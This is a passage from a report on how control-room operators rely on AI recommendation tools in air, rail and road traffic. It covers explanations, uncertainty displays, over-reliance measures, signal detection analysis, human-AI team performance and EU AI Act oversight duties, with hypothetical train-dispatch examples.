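Differences between the tasks partly explain the apparent conflict in the evidence. NASA's pilots had six aircraft to divert, and the explanations gave them information they would otherwise have had to look up. A controller watching two aircraft on radar may already have a solution, in which case an explanation only adds reading. Explanations are most likely to help when operators lack information or see the problem differently from the system. Only the operators know when that is the case, so they should be able to open an explanation on request. One interviewed controller suggested a "Why?" button for this. The explanation should name facts that operators can check elsewhere.

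### With or without stated uncertainty

Showing operators how uncertain a recommendation is should lead them to check weak advice more and strong advice less. Zhang and colleagues consider this more promising than explanations, because several experiments found that people relied on a model more appropriately when they could see its confidence. But the confidence figure has to be accurate. Of 200 recommendations that a tool labels "90 per cent", about 180 should prove right. If only 120 are right during engineering work, the label encourages dispatchers to accept bad advice when they should be checking more.

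Designers also have to make clear what a percentage refers to. In the NASA experiment, "55 per cent" meant the chance of landing at the first attempt, not the chance that the recommended airport was the best one. For half the aircraft, the algorithm's top-rated airport had only a 40 to 65 per cent chance of a landing at the first attempt. A pilot who mistook this figure for the tool's confidence in its advice could have rejected the best airport available. Pilots did check more and explore more alternatives for these aircraft, which made sense given the risk, although the algorithm rated every alternative as worse.

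An operator may find a tipping point easier to use than a confidence percentage. Suppose that if an express reaches a junction at 10:04, sending it first delays a local train by four minutes, and sending the local first delays the express by six. Each minute later that the express arrives adds a minute to the first delay and takes one off the second. The delays are equal if it arrives at 10:05, and after that the local should go first. From "Express first, unless it arrives after 10:05", the dispatcher knows to check the express's arrival time, which she wouldn't know from "80 per cent confident".

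A tipping point can still mislead the controller if it covers only one of the things that could go wrong. For example, a tipping point based only on when the express arrives doesn't account for the chance that it arrives on time and then stops on the shared track.

### Matched to the operator or to an optimum

An operator may resist sound advice because she would have solved the problem differently. *Strategic conformance* is the match between a tool's way of solving a problem and the operator's own. A close match should reduce under-reliance, because she can recognise the solution and judge it quickly.

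In an experiment published in 2014, some of the recommendations shown to 16 controllers were disguised replays of their own earlier solutions. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other solutions, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected about a quarter of the replays, believing that a machine had produced them.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined three possible reasons why controllers rejected their own solutions: they might be biased against machines, the display might not have made the solution clear, or they might not solve the same conflict the same way twice. The participants were 14 Swedish controllers, five with experience and nine trainees just starting on-the-job training.

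To test for bias, the researchers told the experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20, which left almost no room for a difference between the two sources to appear. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate may not mean that operators think the advice is good.

The trainees tested two displays showing which headings and speeds other aircraft blocked. They found the more detailed display easier to understand but did not accept more advice with it. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

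To test consistency, the researchers gave all 14 controllers the same conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one definition, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other may vary which aircraft they turn, so an exact replay of their own earlier solution could look like somebody else's.

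Westin and colleagues think this kind of variation could explain the rejections, but they did not establish that it does. The explanation would fit the numbers, since a controller who chooses her usual solution three times out of four, and accepts only what she would do at that moment, would reject a quarter of her own replays even with no bias against automation.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the MAHALO project's trials in Italy and Sweden with 34 working controllers, of whom they analysed 32. (The project's guidelines give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.) Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice: one based on their own solutions, one based on the group's, and one optimised to keep aircraft apart with little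 extra flying, regardless of the controllers' habits.

The trials also varied how much explanation controllers saw. At the lowest level, they saw only a line for the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of blocked headings and speeds, and the highest added text that included the distance the tool intended to keep between the aircraft.

| Trial and conflict | Distance intended by the optimised advice | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
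|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Personal advice did not consistently do better. One reason may be that the researchers had only six solutions per conflict from each controller, and most controllers' solutions varied. This was too little data for machine learning, so they built the personal models by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions.

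The supposed optimum also differed between the Italian and Swedish trials. Both used the same two conflicts, but the researchers gave the optimising software different options in each trial. For conflict A, the software's target separation was 6.6 nautical miles in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden. Both are above the usual minimum of five, and the better choice depends on how much extra flying the additional separation is worth. A controller who changes "optimal" advice may only be weighing that trade-off differently.

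The level of explanation had no significant effect overall, though acceptance tended to be lower with more explanation. To see why, the researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the distance in the optimised advice. Those who were close generally responded better to the advice. The others tended to respond worse as the explanation became fuller, presumably because it showed them that the tool's target was a distance they did not like. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation, the median change to the intended distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second.

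This comparison is tentative, because it involved many statistical tests on groups of only seven or nine people. But it fits the interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, in which controllers saw little need for an explanation when the advice matched their plan. It also suggests that an explanation can lower acceptance by showing the controller a difference that matters to her, as it is meant to.

None of the seven measures in the trials shows whether controllers' changes made the outcome better or worse. The work was also easier than a normal shift because software handled the routine tasks, each run contained one conflict, and each controller faced the same two conflicts nine times.

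Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that advice brings the most benefit when it is closely matched to the controller and comes with little explanation. In their view, a tool that does the right thing does not need to be transparent. But in these trials, "the right thing" largely meant what the controller would have done anyway. If a controller is about to make a mistake, a tool that copies her will recommend the same mistake and appear to confirm her judgement.

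For example, a controller might choose a poor solution in 10 conflicts out of 100, and an independent tool in 5. If their errors are unrelated, the tool will suggest a better solution in nine or ten of her ten poor cases. A tool that copied her perfectly would suggest the same poor solution in all ten.

Matching can also make it harder to hand over a sector, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing and why. The guidelines propose that a tool should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain any departure from them. According to the guidelines, the distance between aircraft is the most suitable preference to adjust for. Similarly, a railway dispatcher might set the gap she prefers between trains at a junction. The railway should decide which trains get priority and apply that to all dispatchers, because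 it affects passengers and other operators.

### Continuous information instead of a verdict

A tool can also leave out the recommendation and keep the operator informed about her options. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport when an emergency prevented them from reaching their destination. There were four versions of the tool:

- **Recommendations:** after the pilot entered the type of emergency, the tool ranked the surrounding airports and recommended up to three.
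- **Continuous support:** the tool recommended nothing, but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, even while the flight was normal.
- **Both:** the tool gave continuous support during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.
- **Neither:** the pilot had the same basic map and airport data, without AI.

A recommendation encourages people to reason backwards, from the proposed answer to reasons for accepting it. A dispatcher can therefore approve a plan to hold the local train without thinking of platform 5. Continuous support should help people reason forwards, from the situation to a decision.

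With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters the tool did not cover, and they accepted this support better than recommendations alone. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. The researchers also expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance, but they do not list this among their main findings. Faster decisions and broader thinking are useful in an emergency, but neither proves that the pilots chose better airports.

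Showing information continuously can also create over-reliance. If the tool marks problems in yellow and red, a pilot may assume that an airport without marks has no problems, and a controller may assume that a sector without alerts has no conflicts. The marks also draw attention throughout the shift, including the many hours when nobody needs them.

The approach suits work in which people already plan ahead. Pilots keep an alternative airport in mind during normal flight, and signallers similarly watch the approaches to junctions. A display showing where trains will need the same track in the next 20 minutes would support that habit. It would also fill a gap in Automatic Route Setting, which does not forecast its own choices. Road operators cannot prepare for a particular crash in the same way, but they could see in advance which diversion routes are already full.

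Information and recommendations can also share a display. MAHALO's diagram of blocked headings explained the tool's advice, but controllers could also use it to find their own solutions.

### A worked screen for reordering two trains

The table below describes a hypothetical, untested screen for the junction where the express meets the local. The forecast and its sources appear at 09:50, the rest appears at 09:56, and the dispatcher must decide by 10:00.

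| Element | What appears on the screen | What the dispatcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Local due 10:03, express due 10:04, both need the shared track | Whether there is a conflict at all, before she sees a proposal |
| Sources | Express position from track sensor, 20 seconds old; no driver report entered | Whether the data are current, and whether she knows something the tool does not |
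| Recommendation | Express first | Whether it matches the order she had in mind |
| Both options | Express first: local loses 4 minutes. Local first: express loses 6 | How much delay she would add by choosing the other order |
| Tipping point | Local first is better if the express arrives after 10:05 | Which fact to confirm, and whom to call |
| Likely range | Express expected between 10:03 and 10:06 | Whether an ordinary delay could reverse the advice |
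| Objective | Counts train delay; leaves out passengers, connections and crew hours | Whether something the tool leaves out should decide the matter |
| Deadline | Decide by 10:00; with no decision, the local goes first | Whether she has time for a call, and what happens if she does nothing |
| Trial change | A box for entering a delay or an extra stop | Whether the advice still holds after she adds what she knows |

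The tipping point falls inside the likely range, so she can see that the recommendation is weak. The objective also matters because, if she knows that the local is much fuller than the express, she may send the local first even though that adds two minutes of train delay.

At 09:57, the driver calls about the faulty door, which will hold the express on the shared track for ten minutes. The dispatcher sees from the sources line that the tool has no driver report. She enters the ten-minute stop, which raises the local's expected delay from four minutes to about 14 if the express goes first. The recommendation changes to "local first". If she has no time to type, she can reject the original advice with one click.

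She may not be able to read nine elements while on the telephone, so the first view could show only the recommendation, the tipping point, the deadline and the sources, with the others available on request. The sources line takes up space and she will usually learn nothing new from it, but without it she could easily assume that the tool had already accounted for the faulty door.

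## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Showing the source of a recommendation's data is worth the screen space only if it helps dispatchers catch more wrong recommendations. Their acceptance rate does not measure this, because it counts correct and wrong recommendations together.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations about train order, and 950 are correct. The dispatcher accepts 931 of the correct ones and 30 of the 50 wrong ones.

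| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Advice wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |

Her acceptance rate is 96.1 per cent. Three other figures from the same table are more useful:

- The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts: 30 ÷ 50, or 60 per cent.
- The *under-reliance rate* is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects: 19 ÷ 950, or 2 per cent.
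- *Team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are good. If every rejection of wrong advice leads to a good decision and every rejection of sound advice to a bad one, it is (931 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 95.1 per cent.

If she had accepted every recommendation, 95.0 per cent of her decisions would have been good. She caught 20 errors but rejected 19 sound recommendations, so her checking added only one good decision in a thousand.

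Operators who perform very differently can have the same acceptance rate. A dispatcher who accepted all 50 wrong recommendations and rejected 39 sound ones would also have an acceptance rate of 96.1 per cent, with a team accuracy of 91.1 per cent. Another who accepted every sound recommendation and 11 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, but a team accuracy of 98.9 per cent.

The assumption about rejections is a simplification, because a dispatcher who rejects a bad train order may choose another bad one, and after rejecting a good order she may find one that works just as well. If 15 of her 20 justified rejections and 10 of her 19 unjustified ones led to good decisions, team accuracy would be 95.6 per cent. An evaluator therefore has to judge the order she chose as well as the one she rejected. The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a change to a recommendation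 counts as a rejection. If a controller makes a recommended turn five degrees wider, for example, the evaluator should record both headings.

The table also leaves out events the tool missed. If the tool raised no alert about two converging aircraft, the log contains no recommendation to count. One solution is to treat the lack of an alert as advice to do nothing, and to count that advice as wrong whenever someone needed to act. Finding those cases requires a record that does not depend on the tool, such as radar data.

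### Agreement without reliance

A dispatcher who accepts a sound recommendation may not have relied on it. If she had already decided to send the express first, the recommendation did not change her decision. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgement and the advice are the same.

Researchers often measure whether reliance is appropriate by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour, 20 of which used this procedure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice.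 *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

For example, a dispatcher chooses between two train orders 200 times, and her first choice matches the tool's 160 times. The tool is right in 30 of the other 40 cases, and she switches to its answer in 18 of them. She is right in the remaining 10, and she keeps her answer in six. Both measures are 60 per cent. Her final decisions match the tool's 91 per cent of the time, but most of them already matched before she saw its advice.

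Asking for a first answer has the drawbacks of cognitive forcing, so the method suits a simulator better than live traffic. It has also rarely been tested with trained operators, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

### Telling wrong advice from sound advice

A dispatcher who becomes more suspicious of a tool may reject more good advice along with the bad, without getting better at telling the two apart. *Signal detection theory* separates her ability to tell them apart from her general readiness to reject advice. Psychologists first proposed it for studying the senses, as the primer in *Beyond detection rate* explains. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair output from AI.

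Here the signal is a wrong recommendation, and rejecting it counts as detecting it. The dispatcher's hit rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40. Her false-alarm rate is the share of sound recommendations she rejects, 19 ÷ 950, or 0.02. (These are her false alarms about the tool, not the tool's false alarms about the traffic.) The next step is to convert each rate into a z-score, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. The z-scores are −0.25 and −2.05, and they give two results:

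- Sensitivity: *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80
- Response bias: *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 2.05) = 1.15

Suppose each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to her, and she rejects any that passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is how much more suspicious the average wrong recommendation looks than the average sound one, in standard deviations. At zero, she could not tell them apart. At 1.80, if she compared a wrong recommendation with a sound one, she would pick out the wrong one about 90 per cent of the time.

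Response bias is how far her threshold is above or below the midpoint between those two averages. A positive value means she needs strong grounds to reject a recommendation. At 1.15, her threshold is higher than the average suspicion that wrong recommendations arouse, so she accepts most of them even though she is fairly good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

A manager could try to fix this by telling her to be more suspicious. If she moved her threshold to the midpoint, she would catch 41 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but she would also reject 175 sound ones, and team accuracy would fall to 81.6 per cent. Better information might instead raise her sensitivity to 3. If she still rejected only 2 per cent of sound recommendations, she would again catch 41 of the wrong ones, and team accuracy would rise to 97.2 per cent.

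Sensitivity therefore depends on the control room as well as the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect relevant cues as one of its preconditions for successful monitoring. Even an alert dispatcher lacks a useful cue about faulty doors if there is no phone line to the drivers.

The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally for sound and wrong advice. They also can't be computed if the operator never rejects sound advice, because a rate of zero has no finite z-score. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which here adds a half to each count of rejections and one to each total. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, used this remedy.

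Anyone comparing studies should also check what each one counts as a hit. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. By this convention, the same dispatcher would have the same sensitivity but a bias of −1.15.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Team accuracy gives every bad decision the same weight. Suppose accepting a wrong train order causes ten minutes of delay and rejecting a sound one causes two. The dispatcher's errors then cause 338 minutes of delay (30 × 10 + 19 × 2), compared with 500 if she had accepted everything. Her checking hardly improved accuracy, but it cut the delay by about a third. If the two delays were swapped, her errors would cause 250 minutes, compared with 100 for accepting everything, so her checking would increase the delay.

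The costs also determine how suspicious she should be. In signal detection theory, people can adjust their threshold to suit the payoffs of hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

*c* = ln(*r* × *k*) ÷ *d′*

where *r* is the number of sound recommendations for each wrong one (19 here) and *k* is the cost of rejecting a sound recommendation divided by the cost of accepting a wrong one. The table applies this to a dispatcher with a sensitivity of 1.80.

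| Accepting a wrong recommendation costs | Best *c* | Wrong ones caught, of 50 | Sound ones rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as rejecting a sound one | 1.64 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 times as much | 0.74 | 28 | 48 |
| 50 times as much | −0.54 | 46 | 341 |

If both errors are equally harmful, her actual bias of 1.15 makes her slightly too ready to reject advice. If accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, she is not ready enough to reject advice. In the last row, even an operator using the best threshold would reject more than a third of the sound advice and still accept four wrong recommendations. The errors of such a tool need to be easier to spot before anybody relies on it, because changing the operator's attitude will not be enough.

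These averages can hide the most serious errors. If a controller accepts 30 wrong recommendations, 29 might each add a minute of flying time and one might turn an aircraft towards another. Evaluators need to count safety-critical errors separately, so that many small savings in delay cannot offset a loss of separation.

### Deciding which recommendations were wrong

All these calculations require somebody to know which 50 recommendations were wrong. Researchers in other fields often choose tasks with known answers. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews, for example, an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes that used nutritional rules to define correct decisions, and one on loans that used a public dataset. Reordering twelve trains after a signal failure has no such answer key. The operator's own rejections cannot provide one, because if a recommendation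 counted as wrong only when she rejected it, her over-reliance rate would always be zero.

An evaluator first has to decide whether "wrong" means unreasonable given what people knew at the time or bad in its result. Both definitions can be useful. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations came from faulty position reports that nobody in the control room could have detected, and the dispatcher accepted all 20 of those and 10 of the other 30. Her over-reliance rate is 60 per cent overall, which matters to the railway because all 30 wrong recommendations she accepted affected trains. For errors she could have caught, the rate is 33 per cent, which is a fairer measure of how well she checks.

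A panel of experienced operators can review the recorded traffic and judge each recommendation. The panel should see only what the operator could have known at the time, without the outcome or the operator's decision. It should judge whether the recommendation was acceptable, not whether its members would have done the same. In the experiment by Westin and colleagues, individual controllers did not always solve the same conflict in the same way, so a panel asked for its preferred solution would label many sound recommendations as wrong. Panels can consider things that a model leaves out, such as a crew about to run out of working hours. But reviewing hundreds of cases is slow, and experts who all trained at the same centre may overlook the same things.

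A simulator can replay the same traffic with the recommended action and with the alternative, but each needs many runs because small chance events can change the outcome. If sending the express first causes less delay in 70 runs out of 100, it was a reasonable choice even if it caused more delay on the actual day. The results are only reliable if the simulator is accurate. If the developers trained the tool on that same simulator, bad advice based on a false assumption in it will look good in the replay. Road diversions are especially hard to replay because the result depends on how many drivers would have obeyed the signs.

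An evaluator can set bounds on outcomes instead of naming a single best answer. For trains, she could calculate the least delay that any plan could have achieved with perfect hindsight. A recommendation would count as sound if its delay was within two minutes of that minimum, and as wrong if it added more than ten minutes to it or broke a safety rule. Anything in between would stay unclassified.

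The unclassified cases turn the over-reliance rate into a range. If 40 recommendations were clearly wrong and the operator accepted 26 of them, the rate is 65 per cent. If another 30 were unclear and she accepted 27 of those, the rate could be anywhere from 60 to 79 per cent. The low figure assumes that, of the unclear recommendations, only the three she rejected were wrong (26 ÷ 43), and the high figure assumes that only the 27 she accepted were wrong (53 ÷ 67). A report that gives only the 65 per cent leaves out this uncertainty.

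### Finding out why an operator accepted wrong advice

An over-reliance rate does not show why dispatchers accept a wrong recommendation. One dispatcher may never have looked at the source of the data, while another looked but did not realise that the data was out of date. The first may need more time or fewer other tasks, while the second needs a clearer display. Other measures can help to distinguish these cases, though each has gaps.

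| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Information opened and calls made before accepting | Whether she looked for evidence beyond the recommendation | What she read on the main screen or already knew |
| Time to accept | Whether she had time to check | What she did with that time |
| Eye movements | Where she looked and for how long | Whether she understood what she saw |
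| Trust questionnaire | What she believes about the tool | Whether the belief is justified, and what she does under pressure |
| Workload scale | How demanding the work felt | Whether it felt easy because the tool helped or because she stopped checking |
| Situation-awareness probe | What she knows about the traffic at that moment | Whether she would use it to question the advice |

The software can record which details an operator opens and how long she takes to respond, without interrupting her. Response times are easy to misread. A signaller who accepts a train order after two seconds may not have checked it, or may have worked out the same order five minutes earlier. One who takes 40 seconds may have been on the phone about something else.

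An observer in the room can notice some things that the software cannot. In their study of British signallers, Balfe and colleagues recorded monitoring as active when the signaller was sitting up and passive when he was sitting back. In a pilot study, they had noticed that signallers waiting for the right moment to intervene often watched the screen intently with a hand on the trackerball. Posture is only a rough guide to attention, because a signaller can sit up while thinking about something else.

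In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the same eye-tracking recording could both estimate workload and help explain missed or mishandled conflicts. They recorded pupil size, blinks and where people looked while 24 novices worked through six 16-minute radar scenarios.

Evaluators interpreting such recordings usually assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at, which *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* calls the strong eye-mind hypothesis. The paper also describes an experiment by Hunter and Parush in which students watching two converging aircraft were more likely to look back and forth between them than towards the point where they would meet. An evaluator who counted only glances at the meeting point could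 wrongly conclude that the students had not checked for a conflict. The experiment used a single scenario and a fairly inaccurate eye tracker.

The equipment can also fail. *Designs and Algorithms to Map Eye Tracking Data* describes an experiment with ten certified controllers in which the researchers had to discard the data from the first five because of technical problems with the eye tracker and the simulator.

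**Trust questionnaires.** Researchers have no direct objective measure of trust, as Balfe and colleagues point out, so they ask people about the beliefs thought to shape it. Their own questionnaire covered nine:

- whether the automation is reliable, robust in varied circumstances, competent and dependable
- whether the signaller understands it, can predict it and gets enough feedback about its intentions
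- whether he likes using it, and has faith that it will cope with situations it has not yet met

Separate questions are more useful to a designer than one overall score, because a low rating for feedback suggests changing the display, while a low rating for competence suggests changing the algorithm. But favourable ratings are not evidence that people make good decisions. Samu and colleagues describe one study in which conversational explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, and another, on aligning medical images, in which people made better decisions with AI although their trust stayed the same.

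Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) warn in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that if a survey's wording leads people to think of software as a teammate, repeating the survey may strengthen the effect. They also warn against treating behaviour as a direct measure of trust in a team, since people may carry out a joint decision for social reasons. For example, a dispatcher might follow the tool because her supervisor expects it.

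**Workload scales.** In NASA-TLX, the best-known questionnaire, people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. They usually complete it after the task, which can hide a short peak in workload. Ratings every two minutes, as in Balfe's simulator experiment, can reveal one, but they add a small task that an operator may skip when she is busiest. Researchers should interpret low workload together with the over-reliance rate.

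To probe a signaller's situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask questions such as which train will reach the junction first. They can also ask while the traffic keeps moving and time the answers. Freezing the traffic tests memory, so it can underrate a signaller who doesn't memorise train positions because she knows where to find them. Questions during live traffic let her look, but they distract her from her work. With either method, the questions can also hint at what to check, since a signaller who is asked about the express is likely to check it. Researchers should therefore ask about several trains, not just the one affected by a wrong recommendation.

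### Whether the pair beats the better of the two alone

An operator with a tool can do better than the operator alone but worse than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

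The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the pair performed worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help from an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with an AI that was again 73 per cent accurate, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

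Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but they did not test it directly. They also found that neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference on average.

Later evidence is mixed. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, all on generative AI. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only the 171 of 1,955 results that included AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers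 checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it has little bearing on tools such as Automatic Route Setting.

Human-AI pairs did better in the update when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments varied widely and this association may have other causes, but it is consistent with dividing control-room work by stage or area.

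Some recent pairs have beaten both partners:

- In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model and an optimiser scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two alternatives, people with the optimiser or the language model with the optimiser.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AI advisers that were all right 66 per cent of the time. Gains over the better of the two were larger when the adviser's stated confidence did more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
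- Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 experienced trivia players answer in teams before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The combination did better than people or AI alone, on questions written to challenge both.

The trivia players also show how a second tool can do harm. They missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, but the share rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI system agreed with their wrong answer. A dispatcher could likewise take agreement from two tools as confirmation that she is right, even if both use the same faulty position report.

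Another way to combine people and AI is to keep their judgements separate. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. They simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 existing decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When correct advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. The second person, who had not seen the advice, agreed with the correct AI answer 71 per cent of the time.

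The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. That could work for planning tomorrow's sectors, but not for two jets four minutes apart. Compared with advice, the procedure did about 10 percentage points better when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, the procedure would lose its advantage if bad decisions did about three times as much harm in the cases where the AI was wrong. In traffic control, those cases could include two aircraft getting too close.

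For a control room, the hardest part of this comparison is measuring the tool alone fairly. A test that leaves out telephone calls from drivers also leaves out the cases in which the dispatcher knows something the tool does not. If the test in the invented example left them out, a manager who compared the dispatcher's 95.1 per cent with the tool's 95.0 might wrongly conclude that she adds almost nothing. The operator, the tool and the pair should all be tested on the same traffic, including the calls, and the tool should receive only the information it would have in service.

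## What laws and safety regulators require of human oversight

An organisation may have a legal duty to show that its operators can catch a tool's errors, depending on what the operators control and what the tool does. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the most detailed duties. These apply directly to some road traffic tools, while aviation and main-line rail mostly follow their own safety laws.

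The Act applies its strictest requirements to *high-risk* systems, a legal class with its own tests. The duties fall on the *provider*, usually the supplier, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the tool. The Act's term "operator" confusingly refers to organisations like these. Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight, place no duties on the signaller or traffic manager personally.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

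Article 14 is mainly about design. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
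- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The provider can build the necessary measures into the tool or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since extra suspicion alone led to more bad decisions in the earlier example of 1,000 train orders. The power to reverse an output is also limited, because a road operator who cancels a diversion can't bring back drivers who have already left the motorway.

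Traffic still has to be managed after a tool is stopped. If a signaller switches off Automatic Route Setting, trains wait at red signals until she sets their routes by hand, which is safe but slow. Aircraft cannot wait like that, so a safe state for an air traffic tool has to include a controller who knows the traffic well enough to carry on without it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A traffic manager who may reject a diversion plan has the authority, but lacks the support if they have to justify each rejection in writing during the incident.

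The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a tool in the workplace. If a deployer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

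Neither article sets a maximum rate of over-reliance or a minimum time for checking. The Act also requires some deployers to assess how a system affects fundamental rights and to describe their oversight measures, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, this requirement does not cover critical infrastructure.

### Which transport tools the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for a tool to fall into this category. The tool must directly protect people or property from physical harm, which excludes tools that only inform or optimise. The organisation using it must also be one that its government has identified as critical under a separate EU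 directive.

Two road centres could therefore use the same tool but have different duties. The supplier may not know which customers are critical, but a road authority can require compliance in its contract without revealing whether it is critical.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. A tool that recommends a response to a crash falls between these two examples, and the page's examples for electricity grids could support either classification. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that warns a control centre of likely outages is not.

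The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission notes that a false warning would not cause an outage, but it does not consider missed warnings. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment suggests that a tool that only gives warnings can still do harm when it fails to give one.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the law after the Commission published this draft. It took effect on 27 July 2026. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling a dangerous product an efficiency tool. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the provider's intended purpose determines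 whether a system has a safety function. The new wording does not settle whether a bad recommendation "endangers" anyone when an operator could have rejected it.

ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector specific engagement on AI Act guidelines* reports that traffic management organisations have asked for advisory tools to be distinguished from autonomous ones with safety-critical effects. The distinction is sensible if operators can catch an advisory tool's errors. If they accept almost all of its recommendations, the tool controls the traffic in practice, and lighter rules for it would rely on untested oversight.

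The sector laws for aviation and rail are in Annex I, Section B of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that an AI system tied to a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product. The product must also need an independent conformity assessment. Even when an aviation or rail system meets both conditions, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to it directly. Only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles do.

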